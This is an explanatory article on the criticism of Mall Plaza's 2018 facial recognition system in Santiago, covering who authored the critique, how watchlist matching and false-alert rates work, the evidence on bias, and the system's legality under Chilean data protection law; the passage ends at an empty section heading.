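# Pablo Viollier's critique of facial recognition in Chilean shopping malls and policing

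## Viollier, Derechos Digitales and the Mall Plaza system

Pablo Viollier is a Chilean lawyer who has written on data protection and surveillance. In late 2018, when the shopping-mall chain Mall Plaza installed facial recognition at one of its centres in Santiago, he was working on public policy at Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation that follows surveillance technology across Latin America. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates to establish identity. Derechos Digitales criticised the mall's system soon after the launch, and in the following years raised much the same objections to facial recognition run by municipalities.

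The clearest example of Viollier's own work in this field is a 2017 report for Derechos Digitales, *El estado de la protección de datos personales en Chile* ("The state of personal data protection in Chile"), which predates the mall system. The constitutional lawyer Pablo Contreras cites it in *Orwellian nightmares and drone policing in Chilean municipalities* (2021) when arguing that Chile had no general data protection regime that an independent agency could enforce. Contreras also thanks Viollier for supplying information on surveillance, but doesn't specify which information. Still, the article relies on records released under Chile's freedom-of-information law, and its sources include a police letter about the mall system, so Viollier had some part in gathering evidence as well as in arguing from it.

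The key text in the critique of the mall is a Spanish post on the Derechos Digitales website. Its title begins "Sobre la ilegalidad" and translates in full as "On the illegality of implementing a facial recognition system in Mall Plaza". Contreras and the historian José Ragas (2020), in *La batalla por los rostros*, both list Vladimir Garay, a colleague of Viollier's, as its author and 16 November 2018 as its date. Garay (2019) returned to the case a year later in *Mal de ojo*, a chapter on facial recognition in Latin America, and later wrote a regional survey with Venturini, *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*. Derechos Digitales' *Chile Recommendations* (2018), a summary for the United Nations' periodic review of Chile's human rights record, names no individual author.

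Viollier, whose job was policy, may well have helped shape these texts, but there is no known signed text or quotation in which Viollier discusses the mall system. The documented criticism of Mall Plaza comes from Garay and the organisation.

### How a mall watchlist works

Most people know facial recognition from unlocking a phone. This is verification, or one-to-one matching, in which a person claims an identity and the software compares their face only with the template stored for that identity. The International Bar Association's *Navigating the complexities of facial recognition for public security in Latin America* classes most everyday uses as verification, including identity checks at airports. Garay describes a similar system on the Valparaíso metro in Chile, where cameras checked whether passengers using reduced-fare cards were the cardholders, to detect students and pensioners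 lending their cards to other people.

Matching faces from a mall security camera is harder because the people walking past haven't said who they are. The software has to compare each face with a whole list of stored faces, called a watchlist, to find out who the person is. This is called identification, or one-to-many matching. The watchlist might include people wanted by the courts or people the mall has banned.

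The process begins with the camera. In Hive Mind's *What's worse, a facial recognition system that doesn't work*, an essay he wrote for Derechos Digitales, Garay points out that the camera's position, a hat or a pair of glasses can spoil a match. Next, the software finds a face in the video, aligns it and measures it to make a template. According to the International Bar Association's *Let's face it*, the software then turns the template into a code and compares it with the code for each face on the watchlist. The comparison can produce one match or several.

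Two photographs of the same person never yield identical templates, so the software gives each pair a similarity score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts that name the wrong person, but the system then misses more people who are on the watchlist. Lowering it has the opposite effect. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because photographs of two strangers who look alike can score as high as two photographs of one person taken in different light.

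A longer watchlist also raises the chance of a false match, a problem that affects identification but not verification. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the templates of two different people score above the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. An impostor at a phone or a ticket gate faces one comparison, and so has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. A shopper who passes a camera with a watchlist of 1,000 faces undergoes 1,000 comparisons. If p is the chance of a wrong match in one comparison and N is the number of faces on the list, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1% here. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not for real faces, but the effect holds generally. Software that works very well on a phone can therefore produce regular false alerts in a mall.

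When a score passes the threshold, the system alerts a guard or an operator. In a careful installation, that person first compares the two images and calls the police only if they seem to show the same face. The protection this step gives depends on how long the person looks and how much they trust the machine. Ragas's account of the Mall Plaza launch includes neither a threshold nor a procedure for checking alerts.

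The facial recognition system at the Mall of America in the United States is better described. According to ID Tech Wire's *Mall of America Introduces Facial Recognition Security System*, the mall's watchlist holds people who have trespassed there or whom the police have flagged as threats, and the system does not store images of people who fail to match. The mall's head of security said, "Our system is not scanning faces to go find out who you are." That fairly describes the system's purpose, but the software must still measure every shopper's face to establish that it is not on the list. Deleting the images afterwards reduces what the mall keeps, but every shopper is still scanned.

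### The launch at Los Dominicos

Mall Plaza presented its cameras in November 2018 at its Los Dominicos centre in Las Condes, a wealthy municipality in eastern Santiago. The technology site FayerWayer was already reporting doubts about privacy on 9 November. Three months earlier, transport authorities had announced facial recognition against fare evasion in Valparaíso, and Ragas notes that the public had not openly questioned it. Ragas attributes the stronger criticism of the mall's system to its purpose and ownership, because the transport scheme had a specific aim, while the mall raised the prospect of a private database of the faces of citizens and customers.

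Gabriel Silber, a Christian Democrat member of Chile's Chamber of Deputies, said publicly that Chileans' sensitive, private information should not go to a third party to use at its own discretion. He was also worried that no law regulated the private use of facial recognition.

The mall's announcement about the police is fairly clear, but what the police actually did is much less clear. Ragas reports that, according to the announcement, the system would check visitors' faces against the database of the Policía de Investigaciones (PDI), Chile's plain-clothes investigative police. Derechos Digitales likewise told the United Nations that the company had announced police support for the processing, and added that there was no further legal authorisation for it. In the same passage, Derechos Digitales noted that the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team had sold malware to the Chilean police in 2015,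 evidently as a reason for unease about the partnership.

The PDI denied the arrangement, saying that it was not analysing images in real time. But the mall's operations manager said that only the PDI analysed the images, and that "we do not keep any information". Ragas takes both statements from a single newspaper article published in June 2019, seven months after the launch.

These accounts are difficult to reconcile. A watchlist system is useful to a guard only if the comparison happens while the person is still in the building. If the PDI was not doing that comparison, then the mall or a contractor was, and the manager's answer was wrong. The PDI's wording could also mean that officers searched recorded images later, but that would be an ordinary investigative use of footage, not the live check against a police database promised at the launch.

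The best evidence about the watchlist is what the PDI wrote on 24 December 2018 to the Consejo para la Transparencia (CPLT), the Chilean council that oversees access to public information. In the passage that Contreras quotes, the PDI said that 90% of recognitions were wrong and that the remaining 10% were of mall employees whose faces were already in the database. That looks like a trial in which staff stood in for suspects, and the mall presumably supplied their pictures. This doesn't prove that the list held nobody else, but the employees' faces are its only documented content, and there is no comparable evidence that the PDI ever handed over the faces of wanted people.

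Mall Plaza went ahead anyway. On 4 September 2019, more than eight months after the PDI's letter, the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa reported that the company would introduce facial recognition following violent robberies. Garay cites this as the announcement that the system would expand to other centres in the chain. Security had been the stated purpose from the beginning, and the robberies gave it some urgency. That purpose is reasonable, since a mall admits thousands of strangers a day and no guard can memorise a long list of faces, but it remains a separate question whether this system could do any better.

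### Who ran the system, and whether it still runs

Garay calls the Mall Plaza system a private one operating over a semi-public space, while Contreras calls it a joint venture between a private shopping mall and a local government, presumably Las Condes given the location. The difference matters legally because a municipality must show that the law gives it the power to act, while a company needs its visitors' consent or a statute that permits the processing.

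Most of the evidence favours Garay on who operated the cameras. The mall's own operations manager answered for the images, and Silber's complaint concerned data in private hands. Contreras's footnote supports the quotation from the PDI, but the article gives no separate source for the partnership. Las Condes acquired facial recognition later and by another route. According to Hive Mind, it shared a system with the neighbouring municipality of Lo Barnechea, bought through an association of municipalities. By its account, the system had been running for about a year by December 2020, so it started roughly a year after the launch at the mall.

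On 8 December 2019 Joaquín Lavín, then mayor of Las Condes, boasted on Twitter that the municipality's facial recognition system was the best in Chile and the only one. It would be odd for a partner in the Mall Plaza project to overlook that system. But the remark is weak evidence, since Lavín was advertising and may have been counting only public systems. In the same message he complained that the municipal system had no database to compare faces with, and asked for access to the civil registry. Mall Plaza had announced a link to police records for its mall in Las Condes a year earlier.

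The municipality could still have played a smaller role at the mall, such as backing the launch or helping with contacts in the police. Contreras had access to official records and may have seen evidence of such a role. It is safest to say that Mall Plaza operated the system, that the company announced police support which the PDI at least partly denied, and that any municipal contribution remains unconfirmed.

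How long the system ran is even harder to establish. In November 2019 Garay called the Valparaíso metro's the "other" facial recognition system then operating in Chile, which implies that the mall's system was still running a year after its launch. There is no known announcement that Mall Plaza later switched it off, and no sign that the chain completed the 2019 expansion. It is not known whether the system is still running in December 2026. The state has since built its own platform, SITIA, which combines facial recognition with existing public and private cameras, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. It is unclear whether any of those cameras are in Mall Plaza centres.

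### The four arguments

The mall case led to a critique with four claims, none of which is based on a text about the mall that Viollier signed.

Garay argues that facial recognition systems around the world produce many wrong matches, and treats the PDI's 90% figure as the Chilean example. Garay also claims that these errors affect dark-skinned, trans and non-binary people more often.

Garay's November 2018 post gives the legal argument in its title, and Derechos Digitales repeated it to the United Nations a few weeks later. The argument is that a face template is sensitive data, the category that Chilean law protects most strictly, and that the mall had neither written consent nor a statute to rely on. Viollier's signed work comes closest to the mall case on this point, because the 2017 report covers the data protection regime that the mall was supposed to obey. However, the report predates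 the cameras, so it provides only background.

The last argument is about proportionality, meaning whether the intrusion is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. The organisation's position on this seems to have hardened. In 2018 it recommended, in response to the mall system, that companies assess the effects on human rights at each stage of their operations, which would allow a system that passed the assessment. In the essay on Las Condes, written after September 2021, Garay rejected facial recognition in public space outright and asked whether anyone should prefer a system that worked. That question is in tension with the complaint about errors, because better software would resolve the complaint but, in Garay's view, make the surveillance worse.

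## Errors and bias in the matches

Garay's complaint about wrong matches is based on one Chilean figure, the 90% that the PDI reported for the Mall Plaza system. Contreras relies on it too. Viollier has no known comment on that figure or on bias in facial recognition.

### The police test of the mall software

According to Contreras, a CPLT audit made it possible to obtain the PDI's December 2018 report on how the mall's system worked and how often it went wrong. The audit examined how four municipalities ran their surveillance drones, including Las Condes, where the mall stands. By November 2019, Derechos Digitales had publicised the 90% figure on its Tumblr page, which Garay cites.

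Garay writes that the PDI tested the software the mall chain was using and classed 90% of the "facial recognitions made by the system" as false positives. The rest were all of mall employees, so the test produced no reported match with a wanted person.

Neither writer gives the number of alerts. It is also not known how long the trial lasted, how many people walked past the cameras, how many faces were on the watchlist or what threshold the operator set. The PDI wrote roughly six weeks after the launch, so any trial on ordinary shoppers was probably short.

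The number of alerts is missing, so the 90% figure for wrong alerts could come from a short demonstration or a serious trial. If nine of ten alerts were wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of wrong alerts runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If 900 of 1,000 were wrong, the interval is roughly 88% to 92%.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Garay calls the 90% a rate of false positives, but it is a false alert share, the proportion of all alerts that identify the wrong person. The false positive rate is the proportion of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. The thousands of shoppers who pass without triggering an alert count towards the false positive rate but do not affect the false alert share, so the 90% does not mean that the system misidentified nine shoppers in ten.

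The share of alerts that are wrong can differ greatly from the false positive rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people visit a mall in a day, 10 of them are wanted, and the system detects 90% of wanted people. It will raise about 9 correct alerts. The number of wrong alerts depends on the false positive rate, and their share of all alerts also depends on how many wanted people visit.

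| False positive rate | Wanted visitors | False alerts | True alerts | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 20 | 0.9 on average | 96% |

Software with a false positive rate of 0.1% correctly ignores 999 of every 1,000 innocent visitors, but most of its alerts are still wrong when wanted people are very rare, because innocent visitors trigger more alerts than wanted people do. If only one wanted person is among a large number of visitors, nearly all the alerts are wrong. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

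If N people visit and W of them are on the watchlist, the system detects a share d of those W and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. The share of alerts that are false is then f(N − W) / [f(N − W) + dW]. When that share is 90%, f = 9dW / (N − W). The false positive rate f can't be calculated from the Chilean result because the other quantities are unknown.

With the same 20,000 invented visitors and 90% detection rate, if 90% of alerts are false, the false positive rate is about 0.04% if one person on the watchlist passed the cameras and about 2% if 50 did. The PDI's 90% figure is therefore compatible with software that is bad at telling faces apart and with software that is fairly good at it, so Contreras's conclusion from it that facial recognition algorithms "simply do not work" is too strong.

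The people the system recognised correctly were mall employees, who probably pass the same cameras several times a day, whereas fugitives turn up rarely, if at all. A trial with staff as the targets should therefore yield more correct alerts than real use would, so a false alert share of 90% under those conditions is a poor result. This advantage would be small, however, if the mall had loaded only two or three employees for a demonstration.

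The figure is good evidence of how the system performed as configured in December 2018. A guard acting on its alerts would have approached the wrong person nine times out of ten, and the correct matches were enrolled employees. The figure doesn't show how many people the system missed, because nobody reported how many enrolled employees walked past unrecognised. It also doesn't show how the system performed later, since Mall Plaza could have raised the threshold or changed the software before announcing its expansion in September 2019. There is no known second test.

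In its template for information requests, *Solicitud tipo camaras de vigilancia Chile*, Derechos Digitales asks public bodies for any study that estimates a facial recognition system's false positives and false negatives. Such studies seem to be scarce. Venturini and Garay surveyed state-run systems in nine Latin American countries in 2021 and found only three with any kind of audit reported, two in Colombia and one in Argentina. One of the Colombian audits was only an announcement that audits might take place. The survey did not cover shopping malls.

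### The evidence on bias

To support the claim that some groups suffer more wrong matches than others, Garay cited two American tests in 2019.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study did not test whether software could match a face with a stored template, which is a different task. A program can misclassify a woman as a man and still match her face to the right template. The results did give good reason to suspect a similar weakness in matching software, but Garay presents them as proof that facial recognition has great difficulty identifying women of colour, and Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, reads them in much the same way.

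The other test, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), is closer to what a mall does. The ACLU ran pictures of the 535 members of the US Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them (about 5%) with people who had committed crimes. Garay notes that a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Unlike the Mall Plaza figure, the 5% is a false positive rate, and it is very high. At that rate, 20,000 visitors a day would set off about 1,000 false alerts. However, the result depends on the threshold the ACLU used, and 28 errors are too few for a precise comparison between groups.

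Better evidence came in December 2019, just after Garay's chapter, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of demographic effects in 189 facial recognition algorithms from many developers. In the American police photographs it used, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people. A few of the algorithms for one-to-many searches showed no measurable difference in false positives. The study supports Garay on the general pattern but shows that the size of the problem depends on which software a mall buys.

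None of this shows how the Mall Plaza system treated different groups in Chile. No known test of the system separates errors by sex, skin colour or origin, or measures them for migrants or the Mapuche, Chile's largest indigenous people. The only people the PDI described were employees. NIST's finding on American Indians is a reason to run such a test, but it is not a result about the Mapuche. Garay also names trans and non-binary people, but neither of his American examples measures errors for them.

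Bias can also enter through the watchlist. Caeiro argues that police databases in the region reinforce structural discrimination. A false match occurs when a passer-by resembles someone on the list, so if the police have filled it mainly with people from one group, innocent members of that group are likely to be falsely matched more often, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. This objection would apply to the police database that Mall Plaza announced, but not to a list of its own employees.

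### How far better software answers the objection

Supporters of facial recognition can fairly reply that the Chilean and American tests are old. Caeiro, who wants strict limits on police use, accepts that deep learning greatly improved accuracy in the 2010s and that several companies have worked on bias since *Gender Shades*. But Caeiro still considered bias a significant limitation in 2022.

Sellers and users of the technology often support this reply with a single accuracy score. The Mall of America says its software is 99.3% accurate in tests by NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security. The ACLU of Minnesota calls such scores misleading, and their meaning does depend on which error they measure. If the remaining 0.7% were the false positive rate, a mall with 20,000 visitors a day would get about 140 false alerts a day. If it were the share of listed people the software fails to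 recognise, the score would not measure false alerts at all. A buyer needs both rates, measured with a watchlist of realistic length and pictures from the mall's own cameras.

London's figures are more useful because its police have published results from the street. Garay quotes a "false positive rate" of 96% for the Metropolitan Police's trials between 2016 and 2018. This must also be the share of alerts that were wrong, since otherwise the cameras would have flagged almost everyone who walked past them. The Times' *Innocent woman branded a shoplifter by facial recognition software* (2024) gives much lower figures reported by the force: one person misidentified in every 33,000 who passed the cameras, and one wrong alert in every 40 so far that year.

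That is a false positive rate of about 0.003% and a false alert share of 2.5%. The latter is far below 96%, so live facial recognition does not always produce mostly wrong alerts. Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, argued that officers using the system are much more likely to stop the right person than officers working without it. This comparison is reasonable, because a guard with a sheet of photographs also makes mistakes.

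Software accounts for only part of the low share of false alerts. If the two London figures cover the same deployments, there were about 39 correct alerts for every wrong one, and roughly one correct alert for every 850 people who passed, which is a very high proportion of wanted people. The police can choose where to park their camera van and whom to put on the list, whereas a mall's cameras scan whoever comes in.

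If the hypothetical mall with 20,000 daily visitors matched London's false positive rate, it would have about three false alerts every five days. With ten wanted visitors a day, 6% of its alerts would be wrong, compared with 40% with one a day and 87% with one every ten days.

Results from the camera system shared by Las Condes and Lo Barnechea give a hint of which case is realistic. According to Hive Mind, the system's 20 cameras had recognised ten possible suspects after a year. If they had scanned 20,000 faces a day, again an invented figure, London's error rate would have produced about 220 false alerts over the year alongside those ten, making 96% of alerts false. The comparison is rough because masks hid many faces during the pandemic, as the mayor of Lo Barnechea pointed out, and nobody has reported how many of the ten were really wanted. Still, it suggests that most of a mall's alerts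 could be wrong even with much better software than Mall Plaza had in 2018.

The better software would reduce the number of people affected. If 96% of alerts are false, that could mean one innocent shopper stopped every couple of days or hundreds stopped every day. The improvement is strong evidence against the claim that facial recognition harasses large numbers of innocent people, but weaker evidence against the claim that guards shouldn't trust an alert. It doesn't by itself address bias, because the London figures in The Times are averages for everyone who passed, and a small group could have a higher rate even when the average is low.

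### What a wrong match costs

The harm from a false alert depends on what the person receiving it does next. In London, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, who worked for a youth group, near London Bridge and told him he was a wanted man. They asked for his fingerprints and held him for 20 minutes, until he handed over a copy of his passport. The Times reports that a family resemblance may have caused the mistake.

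The closest parallel to Mall Plaza is a case at the British chain Home Bargains, where software from Facewatch wrongly flagged a customer as a shoplifter. Staff searched her bag, led her out and told her she was banned from every store using the technology. The ban did not require police involvement. Facewatch later admitted the error to her.

Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition in 2019 to find fugitives, mostly through cameras on public transport. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino and the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS) challenged the system in court. According to Canal Abierto, they found that 141 of the 1,648 people police detained after alerts were false positives, meaning there was no warrant for their arrest.

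The 141 people taken into custody without a warrant made up 8.6% of the Argentine detentions, or about one in twelve. This rate is not directly comparable with the 90% at Mall Plaza, because the Chilean figure covers every recognition, while the Argentine one covers only people whom the police detained and leaves out any wrong alerts that officers dismissed on the spot. Tomás Griffa, a CELS lawyer, said that those wrongly detained were held for hours or even days.

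Garay opens his chapter with the case of Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police arrested at the Retiro terminal in Buenos Aires and held for six days over a robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city he had never visited. Garay attributes the arrest to a facial recognition mistake. But Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* describes a detention that matches this one and traces it to a data-entry error, in which someone entered the man's identity number instead of that of another man with the same name.

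If that account is right, the software probably recognised Ibarrola correctly and the database was wrong about what he had done. A more accurate algorithm would have made his arrest more likely. The case is therefore weak evidence for Garay's point about false matches, but it shows a source of error that tests of matching software cannot detect. A human check also helps little in such a case, because the officer is comparing two photographs of the same innocent man.

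The courts in Buenos Aires considered both error and bias. A judge ruled in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, and an appeal court upheld the decision on 28 April 2023, according to *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho* (2023), a case digest by MPD Argentina, the public defender's office. Before restarting the system, the city must set up working oversight bodies, publish information on how it operates and investigate whether it affects people differently depending on their personal characteristics. Griffa said biased software might misidentify indigenous people and people of African descent, among others. In January 2026 Clarín's *Reconocimiento facial* (2026) still described the city's system as banned by the courts, while similar systems were spreading in other Argentine provinces.

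## Whether a mall may lawfully scan faces

Even a facial recognition system that never misidentified anyone would need a legal basis for processing personal data, either consent or authorisation by statute. Garay and Derechos Digitales argued that Mall Plaza had neither. The argument below is theirs, not Viollier's, with details added from the statute and other Chilean lawyers.

The law in force in 2018 was Law 19.628 of 1999, on the protection of private life. Under it the argument runs like this:

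1. A face template is biometric data, because software makes it by measuring a person's body in order to identify them.
2. Biometric data is sensitive data.
3. Nobody may process sensitive data without statutory authorisation or the person's consent, except to grant health benefits.
4. No statute authorised Mall Plaza to scan faces.
5. The visitors did not consent.
6. The scanning was therefore unlawful.

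Under article 10, sensitive data "may not be processed, except when the law authorises it", when the person consents, or when a health benefit depends on it. A mall grants no health benefits, so it needs a statute or the person's consent. In 2018, the claim that biometric data is sensitive was much less secure than this rule.

### Whether a face template is sensitive data

Law 19.628 defines sensitive data as personal data about people's "physical or moral characteristics" or about their private lives. Its examples include habits, racial origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sex life, but not biometrics. A year before the mall's launch, Garrido Iglesias and Becker Castellaro noted in *La biometría en Chile y sus riesgos* (2017) that the law never mentioned biometrics and that neither the courts nor the legislature had settled the point.

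They read the definition of sensitive data literally and concluded that it covers data about faces, irises and fingerprints, because these are physical characteristics. They added that biometric data can reveal ethnic origin or illness, and cited a press report of software that diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, from people's faces with 96.6% certainty. People also can't change their face if data about it is stolen, as they could a password.

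The literal reading covers too much. Height and hair colour are also physical characteristics, so an ordinary staff photograph might need the same protection as a medical file. A court could instead limit the category to intimate information like the law's examples, in which case a face template would be ordinary personal data.

Treating face scans as ordinary data would help the mall. Article 4 normally requires statutory authority or express written consent for ordinary data too, but it exempts private organisations that process data exclusively for their own use, for statistics, pricing or other purposes of general benefit to them. Preventing theft might qualify as such a purpose. This is probably the mall's best defence under the old law, though nobody is known to have made it on Mall Plaza's behalf.

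Silber, the deputy who complained that no law regulated the private use of facial recognition, came closest to a contrary view. If he was right, the mall had broken no specific rule, although he meant this as a reason to legislate. Gatica (2020), a lawyer at the firm Alessandri, was more cautious than Derechos Digitales but reached the same conclusion. He wrote in *Facial recognition and biometric data processing* that the law did not address biometric data but that "we could consider it" sensitive data, in which case facial recognition needed express consent.

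Mall Plaza's own announcement also weakens the defence, because the exemption covers only exclusive use and the company promised to check visitors against a police database.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the argument. On 7 January 2025 it ruled against Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, in a case that a mother brought over her teenage son. Applying Law 19.628, the court described biometric data as sensitive and ordered the companies to delete the boy's data. The judges relied heavily on his age and on a separate statute protecting children, and Chilean judgments bind only the parties. His age explains why the court wanted extra protection, but it is hard to see how age could make an iris scan sensitive. A court that followed this reasoning would probably treat an adult's face template as sensitive too.

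### Consent and a sign at the door

Under the old law, a mall cannot obtain consent by putting up a sign and treating everyone who walks past it as having agreed. Article 4 requires the person's express written authorisation after an explanation of the purpose. A sign can explain the purpose, but walking past it is not written authorisation. It is not known whether Mall Plaza put up signs.

Such consent might also not be freely given. In *Escaneo Obligatorio de Boletas en Supermercados y Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), the consumer group ODECU argues that supermarket customers who must scan a receipt before the exit opens cannot freely agree to hand over data, because they can't otherwise leave. A mall is in a somewhat better position because a shopper who dislikes the cameras can go elsewhere, although someone who works there can't easily do so.

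The bigger obstacle is that a watchlist search measures every face before the system can check whether that person has given written consent. Mall Plaza could have collected signatures from the employees whose faces were in its database, but not from every passing shopper. A separate entrance for volunteers would solve the legal problem, but it would defeat the purpose of the search because people wanted for robbery would use the other entrance.

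### Security duties and private property

Without consent, the mall needed a statute authorising the scans. Article 10 does not require the authorisation to be express, but a mall relying on a legal duty to protect its customers would still need a provision that at least contemplates identifying visitors by their bodies. If the duty alone implied permission to use whatever technology protects customers, any shop with a security duty could collect their medical histories if it found them useful. A mall can also protect people with guards and ordinary cameras. Nobody is known to have cited a provision contemplating bodily identification for Mall Plaza. The company did announce help from the police, but that does not amount to statutory authorisation.

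Law 19.628 regulates what an organisation does with personal data wherever it collects the data, including in a building it owns. As the owner, Mall Plaza could set conditions of entry and might have been able to turn away visitors who refused a scan, but visitors did not give written consent just by coming in.

The opposite argument, that a mall is so public that nobody there can expect privacy, is a fair defence of looking at shoppers, and perhaps of filming them, but a weak defence of measuring their faces. Anyone may look at a shopper's face, and a guard may remember it. But a face template is new information that the shopper has not shown to anyone, and it lets a company recognise that person on every later visit without relying on a guard's memory.

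### The submission to the United Nations

Derechos Digitales took the claim that the mall's facial recognition system was illegal to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records. *Chile Recommendations*, the text submitted to the review, states that the mall was "not legally able" to run the system. Derechos Digitales coordinated the text for a coalition of organisations, with support from IFEX, a network that defends free expression.

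The Spanish version, Derechos Digitales' *Los derechos humanos en el contexto digital*, differs from the English in two places. Biometric processing requires "permiso expreso" (express permission) in the Spanish text and written consent in the English, which matters little because article 4 requires consent to be both express and written. The more important difference is that the police would carry out the processing in the Spanish text, rather than support it as in the English. That would shift much of the legal question to police powers, though the mall would still have had to justify collecting the faces.

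Although the coalition alleged illegality, it asked Chile only to promote responsible use of technology by companies through the country's national action plan on business and human rights. It did not ask the government to have the cameras switched off. The review could not have ordered that, since it makes recommendations to states and has no power over a shopping mall.

### Why nobody stopped it

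Chile had no data protection authority that could inspect the mall, fine it or order it to stop. Viollier wrote that affected individuals "must turn to the ordinary courts", through either the constitutional protective action or the procedures in the data protection law. He was writing about Chilean data protection generally, not Mall Plaza.

According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Chile*, anyone who suffers a "privation, disturbance or threat" to constitutional rights through an illegal or arbitrary act can bring a protective action. The constitution protects private life and personal data, so a scanned shopper could in principle sue. But the shopper would first have to find out about the scan, then pay for a case over an injury that may have lasted a second.

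The deadline is a further difficulty, since a claimant has 30 days from the act or from learning of it. In the Worldcoin case, the appeal court in Valparaíso rejected the mother's claim partly because she had given no date for the scan. The Supreme Court reversed this because the company was still storing the data. If a mall deletes the faces of people who don't match, those visitors could not use that argument, although a regular customer could complain about the most recent scan.

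The Worldcoin ruling does mean that a company can't escape responsibility by arguing that it only collects data for a client and has no access to the databases. The Chilean company argued this about its foreign client, and the court still held it responsible. Mall Plaza's manager had offered a similar excuse by pointing to the PDI.

Even a successful claim may change very little. The Supreme Court ordered the deletion of one boy's data but did not order the companies to stop scanning other people. A mall that lost a similar case could delete one template and leave its cameras running.

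In July 2020 Gatica said that a commercial establishment and a university in Chile had announced their use of facial recognition "with great pride", and blamed the lack of concern about consent on poor compliance with the law. SERNAC, the national consumer agency, inspected Worldcoin's Chilean operation and reported to the court, but there is no known action by SERNAC, or judgment by a Chilean court, against facial recognition in a shop or mall. The absence of such cases is poor evidence that these systems are lawful, because it seems that nobody has asked a judge to decide.

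### Biometric data under the new law

Law 21.719, which rewrites Law 19.628, resolves most of the old doubts to the mall's disadvantage. The official text, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), lists biometric data as sensitive data and includes facial features in its definition of biometrics, so the literal reading that Garrido Iglesias and Becker Castellaro had to argue for is no longer needed.

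Companies may process ordinary data without consent when they have a legitimate interest that does not harm the person's rights, and preventing theft is an obvious candidate. This ground is not available for biometric data. Article 16 ter requires express consent, and the company must also tell the person which biometric system it uses, for what purpose, for how long, and how to exercise their rights. The only exceptions are those the law provides for health and genetic data, and a mall could try three of them:

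- **Protecting life or physical safety.** Mall Plaza cited violent robberies in 2019, so it might invoke this one. But the processing must be "indispensable" to that protection. An emergency search for an armed attacker could qualify. Scanning every visitor on an ordinary Tuesday is much harder to defend, since malls operated for decades without it.
- **Bringing or defending a legal claim.** A shop might use this to process a suspected thief's face from recorded footage. It has no claim against the other people it would have to scan.
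- **Permission in another statute.** The statute must expressly state the purpose of the processing, so a general security duty would not be enough. Congress could still legalise face scanning in malls by passing a specific provision.

A mall also cannot justify scanning faces by arguing that they are already public. The new law's exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves is not among those that apply to biometrics.

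A sign at the door is still not enough to establish consent, though the argument for it is slightly stronger than before. Consent no longer has to be in writing, and for ordinary data a clear affirmative act is enough, which might conceivably include walking past a notice. For sensitive data, however, the law requires a written or spoken declaration, or a technological equivalent, and walking past a notice doesn't qualify. The company must prove that it obtained consent. For children under 16 it needs a parent's consent, and the camera can't determine a visitor's age before it processes the face.

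The law also requires an impact assessment before any systematic monitoring of "a publicly accessible area", which describes a mall regardless of who owns it. Derechos Digitales had asked for something similar in 2018. An assessment does not replace consent, so a mall could complete one and still be acting unlawfully. Viollier is not known to have commented on these biometric rules.

### Fines, the new agency and the postponement

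The new law creates a Data Protection Agency (Agencia de Protección de Datos Personales) that can supervise companies and impose penalties. ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet from the government's cybersecurity agency, puts the maximum fine at 20,000 UTM, a Chilean unit of account used for taxes and fines. At the mid-November values in BioBioChile's *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia* (2026), that is about 1.45 billion pesos, or US$1.45 million.

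Repeat offenders can be fined up to 4% of annual revenue, according to Diario Financiero's *Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). For a hypothetical chain with annual revenue of 400 billion pesos, that would be 16 billion pesos, about eleven times the ordinary maximum. Diario Financiero also reports that in 2025 Spain's data protection authority fined the airport operator AENA 10 million euros for introducing facial recognition without the required impact assessment. A Chilean agency with similar powers could act against a mall on that ground alone, without waiting for a shopper to sue.

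But the law did not take effect on 1 December 2026 as scheduled. The agency should have been operating by 1 June. In August it was still not in place, and associations of large companies asked for a delay because of legal uncertainty, according to Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026). On 31 August, the president sent the Senate a bill to postpone the law by a year. Guerrero's *Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the bill as introduced would also have adjusted penalties during the law's first year.

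Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that the version before the Senate in October did not change the substantive duties but enlarged the agency's council from three members to five. On 18 November, 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported that legislators had since shortened the delay and Congress had approved 15 October 2027 as the new effective date. The official gazette still had to publish the postponement before 1 December to prevent the law from taking effect. No notice of its publication is known, but Congress finished with the bill before that deadline.

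If the government met that deadline, the 1999 rules still govern malls in December 2026, and a shopper who objects to a scan still has to go to court. According to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), the bill has the agency's councillors appointed early so that, before October 2027, the agency can explain how it will apply the law. An opinion column, El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argued on 21 November that the delay makes sense only if the state uses it to appoint the council, set up the agency and publish its guidance on time.

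## Police use and proportionality

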